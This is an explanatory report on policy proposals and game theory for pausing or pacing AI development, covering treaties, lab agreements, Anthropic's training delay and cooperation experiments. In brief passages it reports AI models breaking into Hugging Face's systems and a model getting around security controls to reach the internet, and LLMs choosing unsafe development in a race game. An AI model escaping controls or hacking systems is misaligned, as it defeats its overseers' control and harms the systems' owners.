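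They admit that the political will doesn't exist yet and that the United States would be giving up its lead. Finding the chips would also be hard. Epoch AI counts more than 60 very large AI data centers in operation or under construction, with only three of the largest in China (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Inspectors could watch 60 sites, but even with the unfinished ones included, these amount to only about 27% of the computing power already deployed. To enforce a limit of 16 chips, inspectors would have to look for clusters that cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the figures above, the rest of the world also has at least as much AI computing power as China. It is scattered among many owners, but if one ambitious government gathered much of it, the estimate of a couple of years might be optimistic.

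A conditional treaty would place fewer demands on its members. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose letting developers exceed a computing threshold if they accept audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if the auditors found unacceptable risks. States might sign such a treaty more readily because their companies could keep working until the network ordered a pause.

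The members would have to include every state with a developer above the threshold, because a developer outside the treaty could keep working during a pause. Scholefield and colleagues list existing institutes in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. The list doesn't include China, where the closest followers are. If those institutes ordered a pause without China, their developers would again have only their lead of some months before the followers caught up.

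The threshold also goes out of date, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Scholefield and colleagues review proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, and some researchers want to revise the threshold every couple of months. A pause also depends on the auditors recognizing the danger. The UK's institute has acknowledged that its tests can't certify a system as safe, so the order to pause might come too late.

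### Plan C

The essayist Scott Alexander doubts that governments will agree in time. In *Against SURA*, a much-disputed post from the autumn of 2026, he supports working for a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but wants a Plan C ready in case that effort fails. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as ranking a pause among the most safety-minded companies second, behind a mutual pause that includes governments.

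In Plan C, as *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) describes it, the companies that take safety most seriously race to build a lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before a less careful company catches up.

Plan C needs no government and perhaps only two or three companies. They would control the most capable models, and their lead would have to last as long as the safety work takes, and nobody knows how long that is. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic would probably have less than a month of lead to use. Epoch AI's rankings from October 2026 make that plausible. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place, with Google's latest model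 and another of Anthropic's tied just behind them. A longer pause would require all the leading American companies to take part, including any that Alexander wouldn't call safety-minded.

| Who pauses | What they control | Nearest outsider | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | Some of the most capable models | Another American lab | Under a month (CA23) |
| All the leading American labs | The most capable models | Chinese labs | Three months (Raschka, public models) to nine (Freedom Frequency) |
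| The United States and China | More than four fifths of AI computing power | The next closest developer | A couple of years (Scher and colleagues) |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, points out that advancing capabilities to gain a lead also uses up time before dangerous systems arrive. If a company races for a year to gain three months on its rivals, it may bring those systems closer by more than three months.

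Vitalik, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, thinks Plan C is in practice the same as openly racing to win, since in both cases a small group decides that it is the good side and must finish first. Other labs can reason the same way. If three labs each consider the other two reckless, all three will race instead of pausing. Alexander accepts that the safety-minded companies might fail to agree.

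Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that a deal among companies is even the easier option. Each company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others were doing, and companies seldom act on evidence of that kind. (He prefers a limited pause that one company can start on its own terms.)

Parrack thinks the United States could slow down for a while without losing its position, because its real advantage over China is computing power rather than a few months of research. More chips allow more AI researchers and more experiments to run at once. He considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when the United States can't. If four American labs had equal shares of a nine-to-one advantage, each would have only a little over twice as much computing power as a single Chinese project, which is still an advantage but no longer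 an overwhelming one.

### What the companies have agreed to

The companies' employees have asked for something closer to the treaties. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Their statement mentions the intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

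On September 12, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, says the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were also preparing to go public, which gave them another reason to keep going.

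The companies could get that assurance by making an agreement, but doing so raises a legal problem. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging, according to the Associated Press, that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Antitrust law exists largely to stop rivals from jointly holding back what they sell, and a joint slowdown can look much like that, whatever its motive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Even if the suit fails, it gives every company's lawyers a reason to object to a written promise about speed. This obstacle is most serious for Plan C, which relies on private companies coordinating, rather than on a treaty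 or law that would impose the slowdown from outside.

Eleven days later, the companies did sign something. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the White House Accord of September 29, a two-page voluntary agreement between President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy leading models should set up four layers of checks:

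- controls that monitor each model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems it wasn't meant to reach;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor who tests them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord carries no penalties and adds no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Jensen Huang signed it as Nvidia's chief executive, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes him as the company's former chief executive by November.

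The accord commits a small coalition to safety controls but doesn't limit pace, so a company could double the speed at which it trains new models and still comply, as long as it kept monitoring and auditing them. That probably made the accord easier to sign, because an audit costs money but doesn't hand the lead to a rival, as stopping a training run might. Without a limit on pace, the accord does little about the race that Gan's common rule on speed would restrain. A company might slow down if an auditor found a fault that took months to fix, but the accord doesn't require it to.

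The accord also doesn't cover every important developer. Amazon, which released the leading American open-weight model two months later, hasn't signed it, and neither has any Chinese company.

### Few developers, many users

Even the strictest of these proposals would do little to stop a bank from replacing its loan officers with AI. Scher and colleagues want to halt the development of more dangerous AI but let people keep using existing systems, which may already be good enough to approve loans. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, although the United States and China control most of its infrastructure, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). Fewer than ten actors may matter for how fast AI develops, but millions of firms, offices and private people each decide how much to let the software do.

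A few developers could still influence all of those decisions if the users depended on them. Suppose most banks rent their loan model from one of three developers, which run it on their own computers. A developer could prevent the model from releasing money, design the product so that every loan needs a named officer's signature, or refuse to serve lenders that want to approve loans without human involvement. Because the banks' requests pass through its computers, it can look for violations and close the accounts of banks that ignore the rules. If all three developers did this, they would change the practice of thousands of banks without persuading any of them.

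A developer can require a human signature more easily than it can ensure that the signer exercises judgment. A bank could have one clerk approve 4,000 loans a day, or write a short program that presses the approval button. The developer might notice approvals arriving two seconds apart, but it would have to give up a paying customer to prevent a harm that falls mostly on other people.

If a bank downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the developer can't see how the bank uses it or take the copy back, and the bank's engineers can remove the approval step. Banks without such engineers can pay another company to run an open-weight model for them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming and agent tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. They report that one hosting company,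 Fireworks, processes 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI handled for outside software developers at the end of March. Mozilla's report also found the Chinese models far cheaper, so a bank that switched to avoid the approval step might save money on both the approvals and the model.

A three-month lag that may put a lab out of the race therefore need not stop a bank, which can approve small loans in December with a model that matches the best of September. If every closed developer insisted on human signatures, they could delay unsupervised lending only until banks could download an equivalent model, roughly three months after a closed model first became good enough. That delay has already ended for tasks that open-weight models do well.

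Developers keep more of their influence where users always need the newest model. A company that defends its network against attackers with better AI every month can't risk being half a year behind, so it may accept conditions that a lender would avoid. Restraint by developers also works on users who never change the settings, and there may be many of them. Governments would have to regulate the banks to bind those determined to get around the developers' limits, for example by requiring an officer's signature on every loan, whichever model recommended it.

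## The case for restraining without waiting for others

A bank that thinks unsupervised lending is dangerous could keep its loan officers before any law requires it to. In the game with ten banks, this costs it 2.5 and removes a tenth of the harm, so its managers would need another reason to do it. They might expect competitors and regulators to take the danger more seriously after seeing a bank give up money over it, or hope to start talks about a common rule. They might also think a tenth of the harm is worth removing anyway, or refuse to do something they consider gravely wrong, whatever the other nine banks do.

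People who want AI companies to stop on their own use all of these arguments, and each can fail while the others hold. If no competitor reacts to a company's pause, it hasn't persuaded anyone or led to talks. But it has still slowed that company, and someone who stopped on principle has no reason to regret it.

### "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"

Scott Alexander named this position "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA) in his post *Against SURA*, which also defends Plan C. Under the definition Mowshowitz quotes, companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Their worried employees must quit, including those who work on safety and those who think their employer is better than its rivals. A worried country must ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects others to continue. Alexander says SURA's supporters have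 no plan for what to do if the race continues.

He argues that without a global pause, survival depends heavily on how careful the leading companies are, and that SURA would remove the most careful companies and employees from the race. He also thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely.

According to Mowshowitz, Alexander believes SURA makes sense only under some combination of four assumptions: that making superintelligence safe is nearly hopeless, at least during a race; that racing is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz replies that stopping could be right even if all four were false, because there may be other reasons to stop. He agrees that a global pause may never come and that an extreme version of SURA could damage the fallback plan. He expects a moderate version to do more good than harm even for that plan,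 though he isn't sure.

### A pause that can end

Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In the version Irving defends, a leading lab announces that it has stopped research on making AI more capable, or has at least stopped its large training runs. The lab moves the researchers to safety work and products instead of firing them, and offers to work with other companies and countries on a better definition of a pause. If they don't join, it resumes training.

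The option to resume makes a large difference to the cost. Suppose the figures in the banking game are monthly, and one bank keeps its officers for a month at a cost of 2.5. If its example persuades the other nine to restrain for the following year, it gains 2 a month for twelve months, compared with a year in which everyone delegates. If they ignore it, it dismisses its officers and has lost only the 2.5. With p as the probability that the others follow, the attempt is worthwhile for the bank if

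24p > 2.5

which means p must be above about 10%. A bank that has promised to hold out for the whole year regardless would lose another 30 if nobody followed, so it needs

24p − 30(1 − p) > 2.5

or a probability above about 60%. A purely selfish bank could therefore accept a conditional pause on much weaker hopes than an unconditional one. The example assumes that customers return as soon as the bank resumes delegating, which is optimistic. A lab that resumed might find that its customers had signed contracts elsewhere.

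The arithmetic does not determine how large p is. Competitors who know that a pause will soon end can wait it out. In Gan's model, they may slow down or speed up, depending on how many there are and how large the prize is. Supporters of a conditional pause reply that relatively little would be lost if it failed, and that the failure would show how rivals behave.

In Irving's view, ambiguous evidence about what rivals are doing makes a deal among companies difficult. A company that pauses alone can start without that evidence, because it knows what its own teams are doing. But it faces the same problem when it decides whether to resume. If a rival cancels its largest training run and continues with small experiments, it isn't obvious whether the rival has joined the pause.

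*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives a reason to expect such cases. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote it in a personal capacity. He points out that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor or prevent than access to large numbers of chips. A rival could stop its visible training runs while continuing the research that would make the next one more powerful. The pausing company could reduce the ambiguity by publishing in advance what would count as joining the pause and when it would resume if rivals did not join.

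The AI Futures Project proposes something similar for countries. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the group wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the effort is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to get an international slowdown. If they failed, and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

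A government that asks its rival to stop while racing ahead itself may seem to be only protecting its lead. Pausing first is more convincing because the government gives up something of value. The Chinese government could still read the pause differently, for example as a sign of technical trouble or a chance to catch up. Whether the proposal works depends on which reading is more likely, and nobody has tested that.

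### What a lead can buy

Even a short pause reduces a company's lead, so the harm it does depends on what the company could otherwise do with that lead. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, opposes SURA on these grounds. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it. Extra monitoring during training and delays when something looks risky both cost money, and Decker argues that companies can afford them only if they have a lead over their competitors and some power over prices. In his view, if the leaders paused now, the others would catch up and companies would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If he is right, a company that pauses now gives up some of its lead before it needs to.

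Lifland believes that reducing the risk to a very low level requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. How long the slowdown must last may be the most important disagreement in the dispute. If making superintelligence safe takes six months, a company would be foolish to give away a six-month lead. If it takes five years, that lead covers only a tenth of the time, and the best use of it may be to offer it up to start negotiations.

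Carlsmith, who has a similar concern about time, argues that developers need long enough at each stage to make the next one safe, even if AI systems do most of the safety research. He therefore wants governments and companies to at least be able to stop if the evidence gets worse, and he calls developing this ability "building the brakes". He thinks the case for doing so is quite strong and that the hard questions are about what is feasible, especially between countries.

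He also lists several ways in which restraint could make things worse:

- It could give ground to authoritarian governments.
- A badly judged pause could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.
- Unused progress could build up during a pause and then arrive faster than society can adapt to it.
- An international regime could concentrate power over AI in a few hands.

The last of these is among his main worries, but it hardly applies to a company that stops alone. Not much unused progress would build up in a few weeks, either. The objection about losing ground to less careful rivals applies fully, and Alexander and Decker also press it.

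### Refusing to take part

Some supporters of SURA would want a company to stop even if it could not influence its rivals. Mowshowitz opens his reply to Alexander with the advice "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." He doesn't generally judge actions by fixed moral rules, but he thinks building such a thing looks evil by those rules, and that anyone who continues needs a very good reason.

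Vitalik relies on the principle of treating people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He says he learned it partly from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, and he compares it to the golden rule and Kant's ethics. Racing to beat the bad side fails this test, since every lab can believe that it is the good side.

In the basic banking game, the test leads to restraint, because the banks finish at 0 if they all keep their officers and at −2 if none of them does. The test is less reliable when only some banks need to hold back. In the earlier example, where three banks are enough to preserve the skill of judging loans, each of the ten banks finishes at +1 if they all delegate and at 0 if they all hold back. A bank that considered only what would happen if everyone copied it would therefore delegate, even though the ten banks gain most in total when exactly three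 hold back.

Pace quotes the comparisons Alexander used to answer Vitalik. Alexander opposes war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, and he would like a world without nuclear weapons but wouldn't ask one country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs. If a serious attempt at an agreement fails, he sees no duty to make the better side give up.

Pace offers comparisons in which the second participant is also dangerous. In one, Mexican drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens raises its own forces to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, after stopping the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

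The two sets of comparisons differ mainly in how much danger the better side adds. Ukraine's army doesn't threaten to kill everyone on earth, but a superintelligence built by a careful lab might. Alexander's comparisons would fit fairly well if the careful lab's system were far less likely to cause a disaster than its rival's, and if building it made the rival less likely to finish first, while Pace's would fit better if the two systems were about equally dangerous. Someone with a strict rule against taking part in such a project would refuse in either case.

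A strict rule of this kind is much less convincing in the bank's case. Dismissing a loan officer adds a little to a harm that builds slowly across society, and few people would call that a grave wrong. Vitalik's question about what would happen if everyone did it is more useful in this case.

### Anthropic's training delay

Two leading AI companies held back on their own in 2026, though neither did what supporters of SURA want. OpenAI was first, announcing on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller ones continued, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company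 explained that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that early tests suggested its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, which prompted the other big labs to endorse the idea on September 12, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already dissented. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman accepted that the shift toward safety would have a downside. Anthropic's public call therefore won support from its main rivals before Anthropic had given up anything.

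On November 30, Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay as one of several voluntary steps that demonstrate the company's belief in the laws it wants. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

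Lifland reports that the same decision delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, or about 5 to 7% of six weeks. He thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

The numbers differ so much because they measure different things. Six weeks is the delay to the start of one training run at one company. Anthropic's other research continues during that time, so by January its researchers may have found better training methods, which should make the resulting model better than one started in November. The main loss is probably six weeks of help from a newer model, and existing models already provide much of that help. If Anthropic had stopped all its research, its progress would have slipped by closer to the full six weeks, but its rivals would still have kept to their own schedules.

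A smaller measure that applies to every new model can have a larger effect. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it for research on more capable ones. He called this an experiment, and he wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence.

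| Measure | What it delays | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
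| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

The waits add up because AI models help build their successors, so each late start delays the next model. Lifland's figures assume that the rule lasts through the period of rapid progress, which Anthropic hasn't promised. Gould and Bostock point out that even the longest wait in the table is well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. During each wait, research continues with a model that is only slightly worse.

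If the training delay barely slows Anthropic's research, the company probably loses little of its technical lead. The larger loss may be some weeks of sales of a better model. The delay is therefore a smaller sacrifice than it appears from the headline, and a less convincing signal. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh, who cites Reuters. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors don't seem to have thought that the company was giving up its position. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that Anthropic is making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and rivals may find those more persuasive.

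Amodei expects other companies to imitate good practices, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. One company's restraint could spread this way without a treaty, though the evidence is Amodei's own account. He admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example.

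OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed that these limits change over time, and that developers be required to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Altman has also explained to his employees three proposals for slowing down that the industry has discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon discover how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree on one.

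By December 6, neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab appears to have announced a delay in response to Anthropic's. Six days is a short time to reorganize a training schedule. Lotz (2026) also reports, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, that OpenAI had already delayed its most powerful models again in September, after one of them got around security controls to reach the internet. Anthropic didn't make its delay depend on what its rivals did. If it had, it would now have to decide whether a set of principles and two earlier delays counted as joining it.

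## Whether a few more restrainers can make the difference

The craft of judging loans is what economists call a *threshold public good*, a shared benefit that appears only if enough people contribute. It survives among the ten banks only if at least three of them practise it, so one bank's decision to keep its loan officers saves the craft if exactly two others have kept theirs, and otherwise doesn't affect whether it survives.

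In the earlier example, each bank gained 3 by delegating and lost only 2 if the craft died out. Suppose the loss is 5 instead. A bank that keeps its officers when exactly two others do gives up 3 and saves 5. If fewer than two others keep theirs, the craft dies out anyway, and if three or more do, it survives anyway, so in either case the bank gives up 3 for nothing. It gains from restraint only when it is *pivotal*, meaning that its own choice decides whether the craft survives.

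An equilibrium is an outcome in which no player gains by changing course alone, and this game has two kinds. In the first, no bank keeps any officers and each finishes at −2. A bank that brought its officers back alone would fall to −5. In the second, exactly three banks keep their officers and finish at 0, while the other seven finish at 3. If one of the three let its officers go, it would drop to −2, and if one of the seven brought its officers back, it would drop to 0. *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) shows that having just enough contributors is an equilibrium in games like this one. That is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, but it does not settle which three banks will keep their officers, and every bank would rather be one of the seven that don't.

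If the banks can't settle that in advance, each has to guess what the others will do. If each of the other nine keeps its officers with the same probability, the chance that exactly two do, so that one more bank's restraint decides the outcome, is at most 31%, whatever the probability. Restraint is then worth at most 31% of 5, or about 1.5, but costs 3. The loss would have to be nearly 10 for restraint to be worthwhile. With a hundred banks and a threshold of thirty, the chance that one bank's restraint decides the outcome is at most about 9%. Palfrey and Rosenthal likewise find that the equilibria in which players choose at random disappear as the group becomes large.

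Palfrey and Rosenthal also study a rule that refunds contributions when too few people contribute. The banks could copy it with a pledge that takes effect only once three of them have signed. A bank that signed a failed pledge would lose nothing. Nobody signing would still be an equilibrium, because one signature would not bring the pledge into effect. For every equilibrium without a refund in which people randomize, Palfrey and Rosenthal find a matching one with a refund and more contributors on average.

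### When one volunteer is enough

The threshold can be anything from one player to all of them. Spiller and Bolle (2017) note in *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games* that both extremes are well-known games. If everyone must contribute, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. If one contributor is enough, it is a *volunteer's dilemma*, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985.

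Suppose N banks use the same loan model and have all noticed that it misjudges some borrowers. A public report by any one bank would get the fault fixed, which is worth b to each of them. The bank that reports loses c through legal fees and embarrassment, and c is less than b. Each bank would report if it were sure that no other bank would, but it would rather another bank did.

If the banks are alike and can't agree on who should report, each reports with some probability p. A bank that reports gets b − c for certain. A bank that stays silent gets b if at least one of the other N − 1 banks reports. The banks will choose at random only if the two options are equally good:

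b − c = b × (1 − (1 − p)^(N−1))

This simplifies to (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b, so each bank stays silent with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N stay silent is

(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If reporting costs a quarter of what the fix is worth to each bank, the results are:

| Number of banks | Chance that a given bank reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
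| 100 | 1.4% | 25% |

A hundred potential volunteers fail more often than two because, in equilibrium, each bank must face a 25% chance that all the others stay silent, however many others there are. If the chance were lower, the bank would never report, and if it were higher, it would always report. With two banks, each stays silent 25% of the time, so the chance that neither reports is 25% of 25%, or about 6%. With a hundred banks, each is almost certain to stay silent, so the chance that nobody reports is close to the 25% chance that the other 99 stay silent.

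The difficulty disappears if everyone knows which bank is supposed to report, since one particular bank reporting while the rest stay silent is also an equilibrium. A rule that the model's largest customer must report faults would be enough.

Real people do better than the formula predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 people play the game for 20 rounds. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer at all, which is the opposite of what it predicts. Goeree and colleagues can explain this by adding random noise to people's choices in the model. Even if each person volunteers only occasionally, a large group is likely to include someone who does. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), other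 experiments also tend to confirm that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but not that those groups fail more often.

Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tried much larger groups. Her 648 subjects played only once. Each received €10 if anyone in the group volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others. These are the results for the €5 groups, next to what the formula predicts:

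| Group size | Predicted to volunteer | Volunteered | Predicted chance of at least one volunteer | Groups with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 65% | 67% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% | 52% | All 6 |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 51% | The only one |
| 103 | 0.7% | 21% | 50% | The only one |

The theory works well for three people and badly for a hundred. About twenty people in the largest group paid €5 for something that one of them could have provided, but the waste mattered little when spread over the whole group. Groups of 15 earned 93% of the most they could have earned together, and groups of three earned 61%. When volunteering cost €8, the share of volunteers in groups of three fell to 20%, and only 41% of these groups had a volunteer. The finding that groups of the two largest sizes always succeed rests on just one group of each size.

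Delay may be a bigger problem than nobody speaking up. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit them all. Someone invested in about 84% of the groups, but in roughly two thirds of those, only in the last moments. Similarly, if each bank waits for another to speak up about a faulty loan model, the model keeps rejecting good borrowers in the meantime.

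Having more banks probably makes it more likely that one of them discloses a shared fault, provided that disclosure costs a bank less than it gains from the fix. If the legal bill exceeds that gain, the bank isn't in a volunteer's dilemma, and adding more banks like it won't help. The result doesn't extend to every shared good. Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, observe that some laboratory studies have found that cooperation rises with group size, others that it falls, and others that group size has no effect.

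### Known and unknown thresholds

Preserving a craft takes several contributors, and the players may not know how many. Milinski and colleagues (2008) tested a simpler case, where the players know what is required. They put students in groups of six, gave each student €40, and let them contribute €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the group. Half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, but almost all failed at the lower risks.

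A student who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. A student who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps, on average, €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. The groups at lower risk therefore had little or no reason to reach the target. Half of the groups at 90% risk missed it even though they had a strong reason to reach it.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. Unless the group bought 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. In some groups, a spinning wheel set the loss between €10 and €20 after everyone had bought their chips. In others, the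 wheel set the number of chips needed to avoid the loss, between 100 and 200.

| What the students knew | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the disaster didn't harm cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. When the students knew the threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they didn't, they proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more, but at least three quarters broke their pledges.

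This follows from the payoffs. With a known threshold of 150, a student whose nine partners have bought 135 chips can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid a loss of €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each student, who also receives €0.05 for every chip bought. A chip that costs €1 is therefore worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the ten students together. The uncertain threshold has turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which every chip helps a little but no student is pivotal.

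Two of the groups that knew everything failed, each because one student bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold is known, each person's contribution is decisive, so one person can ruin the result for nine others.

Handing the decision to software may help people keep such promises. In a 2022 experiment, Fernández Domingos and colleagues had people play a collective-risk game through artificial agents that contributed on their behalf. These groups succeeded more often than groups of people who played for themselves, although the advantage was smaller when people and agents played together. Participants had wrongly expected the agents to contribute less. One explanation is that an agent with fixed instructions keeps contributing after a disappointing round, when a person might give up or retaliate. A bank could use an agent to keep a commitment to restraint, but only if its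 managers don't change the instructions when rivals start to gain.

### Racing against a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added a competitor. They recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more points immediately. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and nobody knew which would be the last. The player in the lead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. Depending on the version of the game, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything. The chance was half as large for a winner who had chosen it in half the rounds.

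By these rules, two players who always play safe can expect about 59 points each. Two who always play unsafe can expect slightly more in the version with a 10% risk (61 points), but much less when the risk is 60% (27 points) or 90% (7 points).

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people who disliked risk would race less. The data from 338 participants supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that the opponent's last move best predicted a player's next move. When the race was level and a player had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe.

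The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, has weaker support. When both players had just played safe, those further ahead were less likely to turn to unsafe development, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and barely so there. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates suggest leaders were slightly more inclined to continue. The finding that players respond to their rival's behavior seems more reliable, though it too came from a search after the main predictions had failed. It offers some hope to a lab that slows down first, since a rival that copies unsafe moves may also copy safe ones. But each player's risk in this game is private, so the experiment can't show whether people would race less to protect everyone else.

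Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player race to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and it ranged from 73% to 83% for three Gemini models.

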